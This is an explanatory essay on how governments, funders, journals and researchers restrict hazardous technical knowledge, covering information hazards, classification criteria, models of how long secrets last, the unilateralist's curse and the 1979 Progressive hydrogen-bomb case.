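# Legal and voluntary ways to restrict the spread of hazardous technical knowledge

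## What it means to restrict knowledge, and who can do it

Hazardous technical knowledge is know-how that would materially help someone cause large-scale harm. Examples include the design of a nuclear weapon, a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, and a working attack on widely used encryption. Governments have tried to contain such knowledge since the Second World War, mostly through secrecy laws, patent law and export controls. Scientists, journals and companies also withhold some of it voluntarily. Many of these tools suit physical objects, such as crates at a border, samples in a freezer or papers in a safe. People have long argued about whether they also work on ideas. AI has made that question more pressing, because a model trained on the scientific literature may be able to explain hazardous material to anyone who asks, and because AI systems now make discoveries themselves.

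An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Information Hazards* (2011). Two of his examples are the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon and the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A more everyday example, from computer security, is an unrepaired flaw in software that millions of people run. The category is very wide and even includes spoilers, so hazardous technical knowledge is only a small, dangerous part of it. Bostrom did not weigh the harms of information against its benefits, so calling a finding an information hazard leaves open whether anyone should restrict it.

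Knowledge is dual-use if it is useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. Nuclear physics is the classic case, since fission drives both power stations and bombs. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) gives an example from biology: in 2001, Australian researchers reported a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. Some readers saw a valuable contribution to the study of infectious disease, and others saw a roadmap for terrorists. In computer security, a precise account of a flaw helps both the programmer who has to fix it and the intruder who wants to exploit it.

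The term "dual use" fits nearly everything. A US advisory board on biosecurity recognized this problem early and defined a narrower class, "dual use research of concern", for work that people could foreseeably and directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or military equipment. Håvard Rustad Markussen, in *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), would go further and drop the dual-use concept from export control altogether.

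### Ideas and artefacts

Markussen's main example is a Norwegian criminal case. In December 2019 the authorities arrested a professor who had welcomed four Iranian doctoral candidates into a laboratory with a scanning electron microscope. These microscopes have been sold since the 1960s and materials scientists use them constantly, but they can also help in studying the alloys in uranium centrifuges. Norwegian law therefore lists them as dual-use, and passing on knowledge about them may need an export licence. A district court sentenced the professor to eight months in prison. A higher court acquitted the professor, ruling that the work was basic research and the knowledge was already public. By then four years had passed and the professor's academic career was over.

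The alleged export from Norway was knowledge of how to use a microscope. No microscope left the country, so the difference between an idea and an artefact matters here.

An artefact is a specific thing that carries or applies knowledge, such as a document, device, sample or computer file. Inspectors can count artefacts, police can seize them and ministries can license them, but they can't do any of this with an idea. Anyone who has an idea can pass it on for free and still keep it. Other people can also reach it without help, which is called independent rediscovery, and nobody can recall it once it has been shared.

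Rules on physical materials can leave knowledge about them unrestricted. The US Select Agent Program, which Congress tightened after the anthrax letters of 2001, requires laboratories to register and researchers to pass background checks before they handle listed pathogens and toxins. The National Academies point out that the program sets no requirements for sharing research results about those pathogens.

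The physicist Louis Ridenour explained to a US Senate committee in February 1946 that "secret" can mean two different things. If someone thinks of a number and keeps it secret, nobody else can find it out. But if that person keeps secret the critical mass of uranium-235, the amount a bomb needs, others can still discover it, and the person is only telling them that "you must find it out for yourself, without my help".

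Ridenour had already drawn the distinction behind this example in a magazine article of November 1945. *Security Classification of Information*, Arvin Quist's handbook on official secrecy, gives it new names in the chapter *Subjective and Objective Secrets*. An invasion date is a subjective secret because a government chose it, can change it at the last moment, and needs to hide it only until the troops land. A fact of nature is an objective secret, which is the same for everyone and never changes. Objective secrets are somewhat protected because they usually take long reports to explain and trained people to understand. But they have to stay hidden for years, and hundreds or thousands of designers, makers and users need to know the technical ones. Nearly all hazardous technical knowledge is objective in this sense, so secrecy can only delay its spread, though the delay may be long if rediscovery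 takes a lot of work.

Digital files have features of both artefacts and ideas. A file has an owner and a location, and a company can guard it like any other asset. But once it leaks or its owner publishes it, people can copy it as freely as an idea. The weights of an AI model (the numbers it acquires in training, which determine what it can do) are an example.

### The four layers of a finding

A finding has at least four layers that spread in different ways, though people tend to speak of "the secret" of a weapon as if there were only one.

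- Possibility: the bare fact that something can be done.
- Principle: the general idea of how it works.
- Design: the specifications, quantities, sequences or code that somebody would need in order to carry it out.
- Skill: the practical ability to make the design work.

The knowledge that something is possible is the easiest layer to pass on and probably the one people most often underrate. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating a nuclear bomb gives others useful information, since they now know that the effort can succeed. Knowing the principle can be nearly as useful to a capable recipient. Bostrom separates data hazards, where the danger lies in specifics such as a blueprint, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough because a suitably prepared developer can work out the details. How useful a layer is therefore depends on who receives it. A national weapons laboratory may need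 only the principle, while an amateur may be unable to build the weapon even with the full design.

What the amateur lacks is mostly tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. It covers such things as knowing when a preparation looks wrong, or how hard to tighten a fitting. It travels through apprenticeship and repeated failure, and hardly at all on paper. (How strong a barrier it really is has become a contested empirical question.)

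General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime atomic bomb project, gave Congress a similar breakdown in October 1945, which *Subjective and Objective Secrets* reprints. He testified that some of the so-called secrets were established scientific facts that had never been secret. Others were solutions to hundreds of practical problems, such as purifying metals, which other nations could also solve if they spent the money and labour. The largest category was the ingenuity and skill of American workers and managers, which Groves did not expect any other country to acquire quickly. The Soviet Union, with some help from spies, tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

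By then, the US government had revealed some layers of the knowledge. The bombing of Hiroshima had shown everyone that an atomic weapon was possible. On 12 August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government released an official history by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. According to the Nuclear Museum, it outlined the basic physical processes behind the weapons, including fission and the chain reaction. The government kept the weapon designs secret.

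Different layers also call for different tools. In Quist's view, only secrecy can protect a scientific fact, and secrecy can help protect a technical design, but keeping industrial skill and special materials from an adversary takes other measures, such as export controls. The scheme fits nuclear weapons well, because a bomb needs factories and rare materials as well as knowledge. It fits software badly, because anyone who copies a finished attack program gets both the design and a good part of the skill. Biology falls somewhere in between.

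Restriction can also reveal part of what it is meant to hide. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires in this way. Readers who see a gap in a published paper learn at least that something omitted there works.

### Who can restrict, and when

Knowledge can be restricted before research starts, before publication, when someone requests access, or after release, but no single body covers all four stages well.

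| Who | Main moments | Typical means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States | Before publication, at access, after release | Classification (formal secrecy, with access for cleared people only), export licences, court orders, prosecution |
| Patent offices | Before publication | Secrecy orders, which withhold a patent and forbid disclosure |
| Funders | Before the research | Refusing a grant, attaching conditions, ending support |
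| Journals | Before publication | Rejecting, delaying or editing a paper |
| Researchers | Before the research, before publication | Dropping a project, leaving out details |
| Companies | Before publication, at access | Trade secrecy, checks on customers, limits on what a product will do |

Knowledge is easiest to restrict early in the research process. A US National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink observed in 2004 that by the time a manuscript reaches a journal, its contents may already have spread through conference talks and conversations with colleagues. Early restrictions usually come through funding. Under a 2012 US policy, researchers who plan any of seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins must first assess the risk and, if necessary, agree a plan with their funder to reduce it. In extreme cases, the funder can refuse the money or make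 classification a condition of it. Funders can also set rules for research they don't pay for. AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026) reported that a draft laboratory-safety policy released that month by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) would bind every institution that takes NIH money, even for experiments funded by someone else.

Researchers sometimes restrict knowledge on their own. In 2013 a team at California's health department announced a new strain of the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin but chose to withhold its genetic details because no antidote was known at the time. Existing antitoxins later proved effective.

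Once hazardous knowledge has been released, very little can be done to restrict it. A state can punish the person who published it and a journal can retract the paper, but neither takes the knowledge away from people who have already read it.

Of the actors listed, states have the most power to restrict knowledge when the secrets are their own, but they have less power over other people's findings. According to the National Academies, the executive order on American classification covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. The two exceptions are nuclear weapons information, under the Atomic Energy Act, and patent applications. For everything else, the government relies mostly on export rules and grant conditions. Its policies on dual-use biology do not apply to a foreign laboratory that takes no American money. Journals and companies are more limited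 still, since each controls only its own pages or products. A restriction therefore stops working once someone it doesn't cover makes the same finding and decides to share it.

### Prior restraint and the open default

A prior restraint is a legal ban on speech before it is published. The alternative is to let people publish and punish them afterwards if they have broken the law. For most speech, American courts strongly prefer punishment afterwards, because a ban in advance keeps the public from ever judging the material for itself. That preference is harder to defend for hazardous knowledge, because punishing someone for publishing a weapon design does not make the design secret again. A journal's rejection of a paper is not a prior restraint in the legal sense, because the author can send it elsewhere. Nor is a scientist's own decision not to publish, because it restrains nobody else.

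Scientists have reason to publish openly, because other researchers can check a result only if the paper has enough detail to repeat the work, and because careers depend on publication. Openness can also serve security. In 1945 Ridenour contrasted "security by concealment" with "security by achievement" and argued that a country whose scientists can talk freely will stay ahead of one whose scientists cannot. The US Department of Defense adopted a similar approach in 1971 for fields where it held a wide lead, leaving the work there unclassified so that it would move faster. The argument is strongest when the threat is a rival state, and much weaker when it is a small group that has no interest in keeping up and needs only one dangerous method.

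The official American statement of the default is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in September 1985. The Soviet Union was then collecting Western technology on a large scale, and some officials wanted to tighten control over universities. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel had found that universities and open scientific communication played only a minor part in the losses. The panel also identified a small "gray area" of work that might deserve limited controls short of classification, but the administration did not impose them.

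The White House directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes proprietary work and industrial development. The products of fundamental research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, agencies must use classification, and they have to consider it before they award the grant.

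This gives researchers a fairly clear rule that unclassified work is unrestricted, but it leaves almost nothing between secret and public. In December 2011 the biosecurity board asked two teams to cut parts of their methods from papers on bird flu that could spread between mammals. The government had no power to make anyone withhold those parts, and by March 2012 the board had changed its position and supported publishing revised versions.

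The rule also exempts restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", so laws such as those on export control still apply. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article published at the time in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned academics that their relief was premature because the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole.

Later administrations have kept NSDD-189. Condoleezza Rice reaffirmed it after the September 2001 attacks, and the Pentagon did so in 2010. US export rules likewise exempt technology that arises from fundamental research and is meant for publication. Mondaq's 2026 legal analysis, *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, still treats the directive as current, but finds that worries about China are putting growing pressure on its premise that open universities are a strategic advantage.

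The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, places restrictions mainly on people and partners. It describes American research as open and includes the administration's promise to roll back excessive classification. It also sets out plans to bar fundamental research funding to high-risk entities, including listed Chinese military companies, and to vet grant proposals automatically. Under such measures, anyone can remain free to publish and read a finding, while the government controls more closely who may take part in the research.

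## Deciding whether a finding should be restricted

Quist was a classification officer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and wrote his handbook for the US Department of Energy in 1993. It treats the decision to classify as a procedure, most of which would serve a journal editor or a company just as well. Two conditions come first. The information has to fall in an area that the rules allow the government to classify, and the government has to be able to control it, which is hopeless if adversaries already know it or could easily get it. The classifier then asks three questions, which Quist sets out in the chapter *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*:

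1. Could disclosure damage national security, and what exactly would the damage be?
2. Is it reasonable to expect that damage?
3. Would the damage exceed the benefit to the nation of leaving the information open?

The 1982 executive order in force when Quist wrote required only the first two. The third was common practice, but Quist says the government left it out of the order to avoid challenges in court. The previous order had told officials to weigh the public interest in some declassification cases, and judges hearing freedom-of-information lawsuits had then begun to second-guess them. The government still expected officials to do the weighing. Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* shows that Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, keeps the damage test in nearly the same words. The order also tells officials not to classify information when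 there is "significant doubt" about the need, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1*.

### Estimating the damage

For the first two questions, Quist borrows six criteria from the Energy Department and rewords them to fit any technical field. They ask how far disclosure would:

- help other nations develop new weapons
- help them improve the weapons they have
- help them produce materials for weapons
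- harm foreign relations, arms control talks or treaty obligations
- affect national security in any other way
- weaken the credibility of the classification system itself.

The last criterion concerns the people who keep the secrets. If staff on a secret project see officials release something important to save money or gain a political advantage, they take less care with the remaining secrets. Classifying things that every expert knows has the same effect, so Quist also lists credibility among eight benefits of openness. The others include faster progress, public debate and savings. In one procurement, a contractor with security clearance charged about $1,800 for a unit that a contractor without clearance sold for $854 or less.

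Quist lists ten ways disclosure can help an adversary. Several match the four layers of a finding, from possibility to skill. Less obviously, disclosure can reveal which fields a country is weak in, warn of a problem that would otherwise have delayed a rival by months, or confirm a result that the rival already had but didn't trust.

A short statement about which technical approach works can save an adversary most of a research budget, because it spares them the approaches that fail. For example, the United States reportedly spent about $10 million developing a warhead for use against hardened targets. By one estimate, an adversary who knew which approach had succeeded could have done the same for about $2 million. Quist gives these figures in a footnote, citing a 1977 article, and they are a rough guess about a single weapon.

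The classifier also has to judge how much the information would help, and whom. The Soviet Union mastered uranium enrichment long ago and would have gained little from American methods, but a country trying to build its first bomb would gain a great deal, so the United States kept even old methods secret. Other information is too easy to get to be worth hiding. When the leaders of the Manhattan Project decided what could go into Smyth's official history in 1945, one of their rules was to release anything that 15 competent scientists could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. Quist knew of no other case where anyone had put a number on this threshold, and he thought the number was still sensible. The rule is based on the assumption that the principles are known and only routine work remains, so it suits measurements much better than new ideas.

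None of this yields a precise balance. The US Public Interest Declassification Board, in *Transforming the Security Classification System*, calls estimates of damage "more art than science". Quist handles the uncertainty by borrowing standards of proof from the courts and varying them with the stakes. If a subject is crucial to national security, he would have the classifier keep the information secret unless it is beyond reasonable doubt that release would not help an adversary. If the subject is important but not crucial, he would have the classifier restrict the information only if the risks outweigh the benefits, or clearly outweigh them when the information matters to a major public debate. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the classifier should keep the status quo. If nobody can show that an adversary has the information, the classifier should assume that the adversary does not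 have it.

### Attackers and defenders

Quist's procedure assumes that the adversary is a rival state, and it doesn't separately consider people who would use a finding to protect themselves. This omission hardly matters for a bomb design, but protective use is the main consideration when the finding is a software flaw. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) add this consideration by asking whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

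On the attackers' side, they ask whether the attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, through their own research or from each other, and whether they could use it. The people who gain most from a publication are therefore in what the authors call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, skilled enough to apply the finding but not to make it. The range of this zone depends on what is published. A ready-made attack program extends it down to people with almost no skill, while an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had extends it up to everyone else in the field.

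The same two questions apply to defenders, along with some practical ones: how many more people would work on a defence, whether an effective defence exists, and what it would cost to get it to everybody who needs it.

There is a reasonable case for publishing software flaws once the maker has had time to prepare a patch. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes it completely, and automatic updates spread the fix over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users less than it seems to.

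The case weakens quickly outside software. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Some viruses have resisted every attempt at a vaccine, so publishing how to make one may alert defenders without giving them anything useful to do. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case. If someone had published uranium enrichment research in the 1960s, it would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities, and almost no better at protecting their own. A centrifuge blueprint is no help in building a bunker. (Shevlane and Dafoe concede that nuclear weapons may also deter attack, which complicates the sum.)

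The two authors wrote the paper because AI researchers were borrowing arguments for openness from computer security. They tentatively concluded that those arguments transfer poorly to AI, because much AI misuse exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which no software patch can fix. Their framework leaves out accidents and the ordinary benefits of open science, so it can show that publication would reduce security without showing that it would be wrong.

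Assessing every finding against all these factors would take too long. Convergence Analysis, a research group, offers a quicker screen in a 2020 guide to information hazards. The first test is potency, meaning how many people the information could affect, how badly and for how long. The second is counterfactual rarity, which is high if few people have the information and few others are likely to learn it soon. Information of low potency needs no further thought. If information is potent but common, hiding it is pointless and the effort should go into controlling its use. For instance, it is common knowledge that nuclear weapons are possible, so governments guard the uranium. Only information that is both potent and rare deserves a full assessment and perhaps restriction.

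The heuristic and the framework disagree on one point. Convergence Analysis counts a finding as less rare if someone else is about to publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe say that researchers should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their worry is a good one, because if three laboratories each publish on the grounds that the other two will, each prediction comes true because the others acted on the same reasoning. A funder or a journal can follow their rule because its policy covers many laboratories. It is harder to expect this of a single team that can't influence its rivals and knows they are a month behind.

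A finding can also be restricted only in part. A team can publish the idea but hold back the code, or send the details only to people building defences. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, advise choosing the form of disclosure that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. They also advise researchers to look for hazards before the work begins.

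### How long the secret would last

Rarity doesn't last, and secrecy, as Quist puts it, "buys time". Whether the time is worth buying depends on how much of it there is and what the defenders can do with it. A toy model helps here. Suppose that outsiders rediscover a finding at a rate *r* per year and that it leaks at a rate *l* per year, and that both rates stay constant. Then

chance that the secret survives *t* years = exp(−(*r* + *l*)*t*)

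and its expected life is 1/(*r* + *l*) years. The formula is memoryless, meaning that an old secret is as likely to survive the coming year as a new one. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the same kind of model to estimate how long a conspiracy could stay hidden, with a rate of exposure that depends on how many people are in on it.

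Take *r* = 0.3 and *l* = 0.1. Both numbers are invented for illustration. The expected life is 2.5 years, and the chance that the secret outlasts the defenders' work looks like this:

| Time defenders need | Chance the secret lasts that long |
| --- | --- |
| Six weeks | 95% |
| One year | 67% |
| Three years | 30% |
| Ten years | 2% |

A software company that needs six weeks to write a patch will nearly always finish in time, while a team that needs three years to develop a vaccine usually won't. Even a 30% chance of finishing the vaccine in time may be worth having, though, if the alternative is a pandemic. Where no defence can be built, delay can still have political value. Quist cites a report that slowing the enrichment programmes of Brazil and South Africa gave opponents of the bomb in those countries time to gain power and end the programmes.

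At these rates, rediscovery ends three out of four secrets, so even perfect security would raise the chance that a secret lasts three years only from 30% to 41%. Quist's appendix *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure* treats the chance of a leak to an adversary as proportional to the number of people who know. If a team doubles in size and *l* doubles with it, the three-year chance falls to 22%. But if the bigger team finishes in half the time, the chance that the secret lasts until the work is done is 47%, so sharing it with more defenders can improve their odds.

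Nobody knows the true rates with confidence. Quist guessed that about one cleared person in 100,000 is a spy, and warned that his constants might be accurate only to within a factor of ten. An error of up to that size in *l* would put the expected life in the example anywhere from nine months to a little over three years. Experts also disagree about how long secrets last in general. A Pentagon task force wrote in 1970 that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years and might well become known within one. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, said that this sort of claim "flies in the face of the facts" and pointed to a method of detecting submarines that had stayed secret when it mattered. Some measurements exist for software flaws. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports a 5.7% chance of rediscovery within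 a year for one private collection, which would put *r* near 0.06.

The model uses fixed rates, but real rates change. *r* rises as a field advances and jumps when somebody shows that a thing can be done, and it may rise faster when AI systems make the discoveries, as with the cryptographic findings of 2026. The two rates also affect each other, because a leaked hint makes rediscovery easier. In the model, a secret is either fully kept or fully lost, although the principle may get out years before the design does. A friendly laboratory that makes the same discovery and keeps it quiet counts as a failure, even though this may do no harm. The model also omits the size of the harm and the drawbacks of secrecy, so it isn't enough on its own to determine whether a finding should be restricted.

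### When the most optimistic person decides

A secret can also end because someone who holds it concludes, in good faith, that the world would be better off knowing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this happens more often than it should. Their model has *N* people who each know about a possible action, such as publishing a finding. All of them want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of the action with some random error, and each acts if the estimate comes out positive. If the true value is negative and each person has a probability *p* of mistaking it for positive, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

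1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

which rises towards certainty as *N* grows. Suppose publication has a true value of −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single scientist would then publish by mistake about 16% of the time. With four scientists the figure is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. Nobody in the model is selfish or careless. The decision simply falls to whoever has the rosiest estimate.

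One historical example is the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it consumed, which made an enormous explosion possible. He decided to tell nobody, and other physicists who saw the same thing may also have kept quiet. When war broke out, Rotblat feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

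People who have the same finding can discuss whether to publish it, but they may not know who the others are, and the discussion may disclose the very information they are unsure about sharing. If they can't talk, each can correct for the unilateralist's curse alone by asking what the finding is probably worth if everyone else who has it has decided to stay silent. In one version of the model, two people should each publish only if their estimate of its value exceeds 0.54, and four people only if it exceeds 1. They can also leave the decision to the group. In the model, a majority vote works well, and so does letting the tallest member decide, because any rule that takes the choice away from the most optimistic person removes the bias. A researcher with nobody to ask can imagine the vote and publish only if the others would probably agree.

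Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers, and officials with access to the Pentagon Papers would hardly have voted for Daniel Ellsberg to leak them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that a little excess boldness helped. Neither reply settles the matter, but leaked government papers are a poor guide to weapon designs, where the worst outcome is far worse and permanent. A better reason for doubt is that the model assumes independent errors. Scientists in one field share teachers and assumptions and often make the same mistakes, so ten of them may provide only about as much independent judgment as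 three.

The opposite problem arises when each person can block an action instead of taking it. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, and the mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. Suppose a paper would do good, with a true value of +1, and five people each have a veto: a co-author, an employer, a funder, an editor and a security reviewer. The most pessimistic of the five decides, and in the same model the paper is blocked 58% of the time. Adding another reviewer with a veto makes dangerous publication less likely but needless suppression more likely.

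### How mistakes come to light

People fear the mistake of publishing something dangerous. Esvelt (2018) warns in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that it takes "just one well-meaning scientist to irretrievably release" a hazard. If an attack follows, the mistake may be plain, though investigators would still have to work out whether the attacker needed the paper. If no attack follows, that proves little, because someone may still be working through the method, or the danger may never have been real.

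Needless suppression is much harder to see. If a team fails to develop a vaccine because it never read the right paper, nobody can identify the loss. The signs are indirect. Another laboratory may publish the same result without any harm following, attackers may exploit a weakness that insiders had known about for years but defenders had not, or staff in a secret programme may stop taking the rules seriously. Officials have little reason to look for these signs, since they are more likely to be held responsible for a leak than for a delay. *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter in a US commission's report on government secrecy, found that classifiers considered the benefits of secrecy without giving equal attention to the drawbacks.

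This second mistake is easier to repair in principle, because anyone who withholds a finding today can release it next year. That is a fair argument for caution at first, but only if someone reviews the decision later. According to Quist's appendix, only 5% of new US classification decisions in fiscal year 1991 came with a date or event for declassification. The harm from failing to review a decision grows with time. In November 1945, the scientists who drew up the first rules for declassifying the Manhattan Project's work, including Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that close control was probably justified if war was likely within five or ten years. Over perhaps twenty years, they wrote, it "would weaken us disastrously".

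## When a government can classify what private people discover

Under Executive Order 13526, American officials can normally classify a finding only if the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned it. An authorized official also has to make the decision, the subject has to be on the order's list, and disclosure has to meet the order's damage test. The order is still in force; the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, cited it as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, published in August 2026.

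Because the order covers only government information, officials cannot use it to classify a dangerous discovery that a chemist makes with private money and no access to secret files. President Carter's 1978 order explicitly barred classifying such work until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The government can acquire an interest by buying the invention or a licence, or by funding the research under a contract that gives it title. Otherwise, it has to rely on secrecy orders, which apply only to patent applications, or on the much broader Atomic Energy Act.

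### Secret from birth

The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, from December 1945, would have left basic science free and let the government restrict only "related technical information". The senators working on it struggled to draw that line, and news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada made them more cautious. They changed the title of the section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and created a new legal category, Restricted Data. The 1954 Act, which replaced the 1946 one, defines it as "all data concerning":

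- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The only exception is for data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

Unlike other information, Restricted Data is secret without an official having to classify it, and it stays secret until an official releases it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" or "born classified" doctrine, though neither phrase is in the Atomic Energy Act. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, no other kind of American information is treated this way, and the reason is that a new finding about atomic energy might be important enough to need control immediately.

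The definition also doesn't mention who produced the data, and the government has long read it to include the ideas of a private citizen working at home. The Act doesn't stop anyone from having such an idea. Energy Department officials told Congress in 1980 that it doesn't ban mere possession either, and that they couldn't make private citizens submit their work for clearance. The crime is passing the data on, and the penalty depends on the person's state of mind. These were the maximum penalties in 1980:

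| Who discloses | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone | Intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life in prison |
| Anyone | Has reason to believe the data will be used in one of those ways | Ten years and a $10,000 fine |
| Government staff and contractors | Knows, or has reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data and that the recipient is unauthorized | $2,500 fine |

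The middle row is the one that puts a publisher at risk, because it does not require intent to harm. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction forbidding the disclosure before it happens.

It is far from clear that Congress meant any of this to cover private research. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, reprints a history of the question by Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian. In 1947 the Attorney General told the new Atomic Energy Commission that the Act probably did cover private work, but suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin" to remove doubt. Congress never added them. For the next decade the commission avoided the problem by giving companies access to its secrets only under contracts or permits that bound them to its rules.

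In 1960, several companies became interested in the gas centrifuge, which might enrich uranium cheaply in small plants that were easy to hide. The commission eventually drafted a regulation, Part 26, that would require a permit to share privately generated Restricted Data. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, went through the Act section by section in 1965 and doubted that Congress would have taken such a drastic step without saying so. The New York City Bar Association called the definition of Restricted Data "fragile support" for such a limit on private people, and also thought the regulation was unconstitutional. The commission revised the draft repeatedly, shelved it in 1969, and went back to persuading companies to sign contracts that provided no funding.

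By 1979 the doctrine was more than thirty years old, the government's lawyers had doubted it, and no court had ruled on whether the government could use it to stop a publication.

### The Progressive case

In February 1979 a freelance writer named Howard Morland finished an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had used published material, much of it by government scientists, and had questioned several of those scientists. The article had a political purpose, as Morland and the editors believed that official secrecy gave the public a false sense of security and kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

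The magazine itself alerted the government on 27 February, when it gave the Energy Department a copy and asked officials to check that the technical details were right. They answered that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and on 9 March the government obtained a temporary order against publication.

The government argued that public facts can become secret if someone has "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them into something dangerous, and that any ideas Morland had worked out alone were Restricted Data from the moment he thought of them. It conceded that some of the facts were already public, and it didn't claim that he had stolen anything or seen a classified document.

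The public literature suggested several possible designs for a hydrogen bomb, so an article that identifies the right one spares readers from pursuing the others. Judge Robert Warren called this "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys" in his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). His example was a French team of the late 1930s whose equations neglected a basic feature of the chain reaction, an oversight that no nuclear physicist caught for about a year. The argument has no obvious limit, because every good review article collects scattered facts and shows readers which ones matter.

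Warren also based the decision on a second finding, reached after reading the affidavits, that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not public. The physicist Hans Bethe had sworn to this for the government. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, at a time when only five countries had one. The judge did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and a team of talented scientists.

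Warren first offered to send the dispute to five mediators, an idea from a brief by the Federation of American Scientists. The parties didn't agree, and on 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, which was to last until a full trial. It covered any information in the article that the Secretary of Energy designated as Restricted Data, according to *U.S. v. The Progressive*, an encyclopedia entry on the case. In effect, the government, which had brought the suit, decided which passages the magazine could print.

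The secret came out before the trial. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn about the case. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, the Energy Department classified their letter, which identified published sources for the supposed secret, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. In late August Charles Hansen, a California programmer and amateur student of nuclear weapons, sent three members of Congress and several newspapers an 18-page letter containing much the same information as Morland's article. On 15 September the government persuaded a judge in San Francisco to stop a student-oriented paper in Berkeley from printing it. The next day *The Madison Press Connection*, which was not on the government's list of recipients, printed the whole letter, and the day after that the Justice Department gave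 up.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, had refused to speed up the case. In July the Supreme Court had declined to make it do so, on the grounds that the magazine's own lawyers had been slow, and the appeal judges did not hear argument until 13 September. Because the information was now public, the court had nothing left to decide, and it dismissed the case on 1 October. *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. The defendants had spent about $250,000, and the government prosecuted nobody.

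Quist describes this case as the only time the government has gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party who refused to comply. The Berkeley order was a second, but neither case produced a ruling on appeal. That leaves only a preliminary decision by one trial judge, which other courts do not have to follow.

### The First Amendment argument

American courts presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down the injunction before it but said that a government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971, it refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. Justice Stewart's test was whether publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation or its people.

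Warren thought Morland's article met that test for three main reasons. The article contained technical information about a weapon, whereas the Pentagon Papers were history, and their release would mostly have embarrassed the government. Congress had also passed a statute for this kind of data, and one of the justices who ruled for the newspapers in 1971 had stressed that no statute then authorized a ban. Above all, a later court could correct a wrongful ban, but nobody could undo a nuclear war that resulted from wrongly allowing publication. Warren added that citizens didn't need the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

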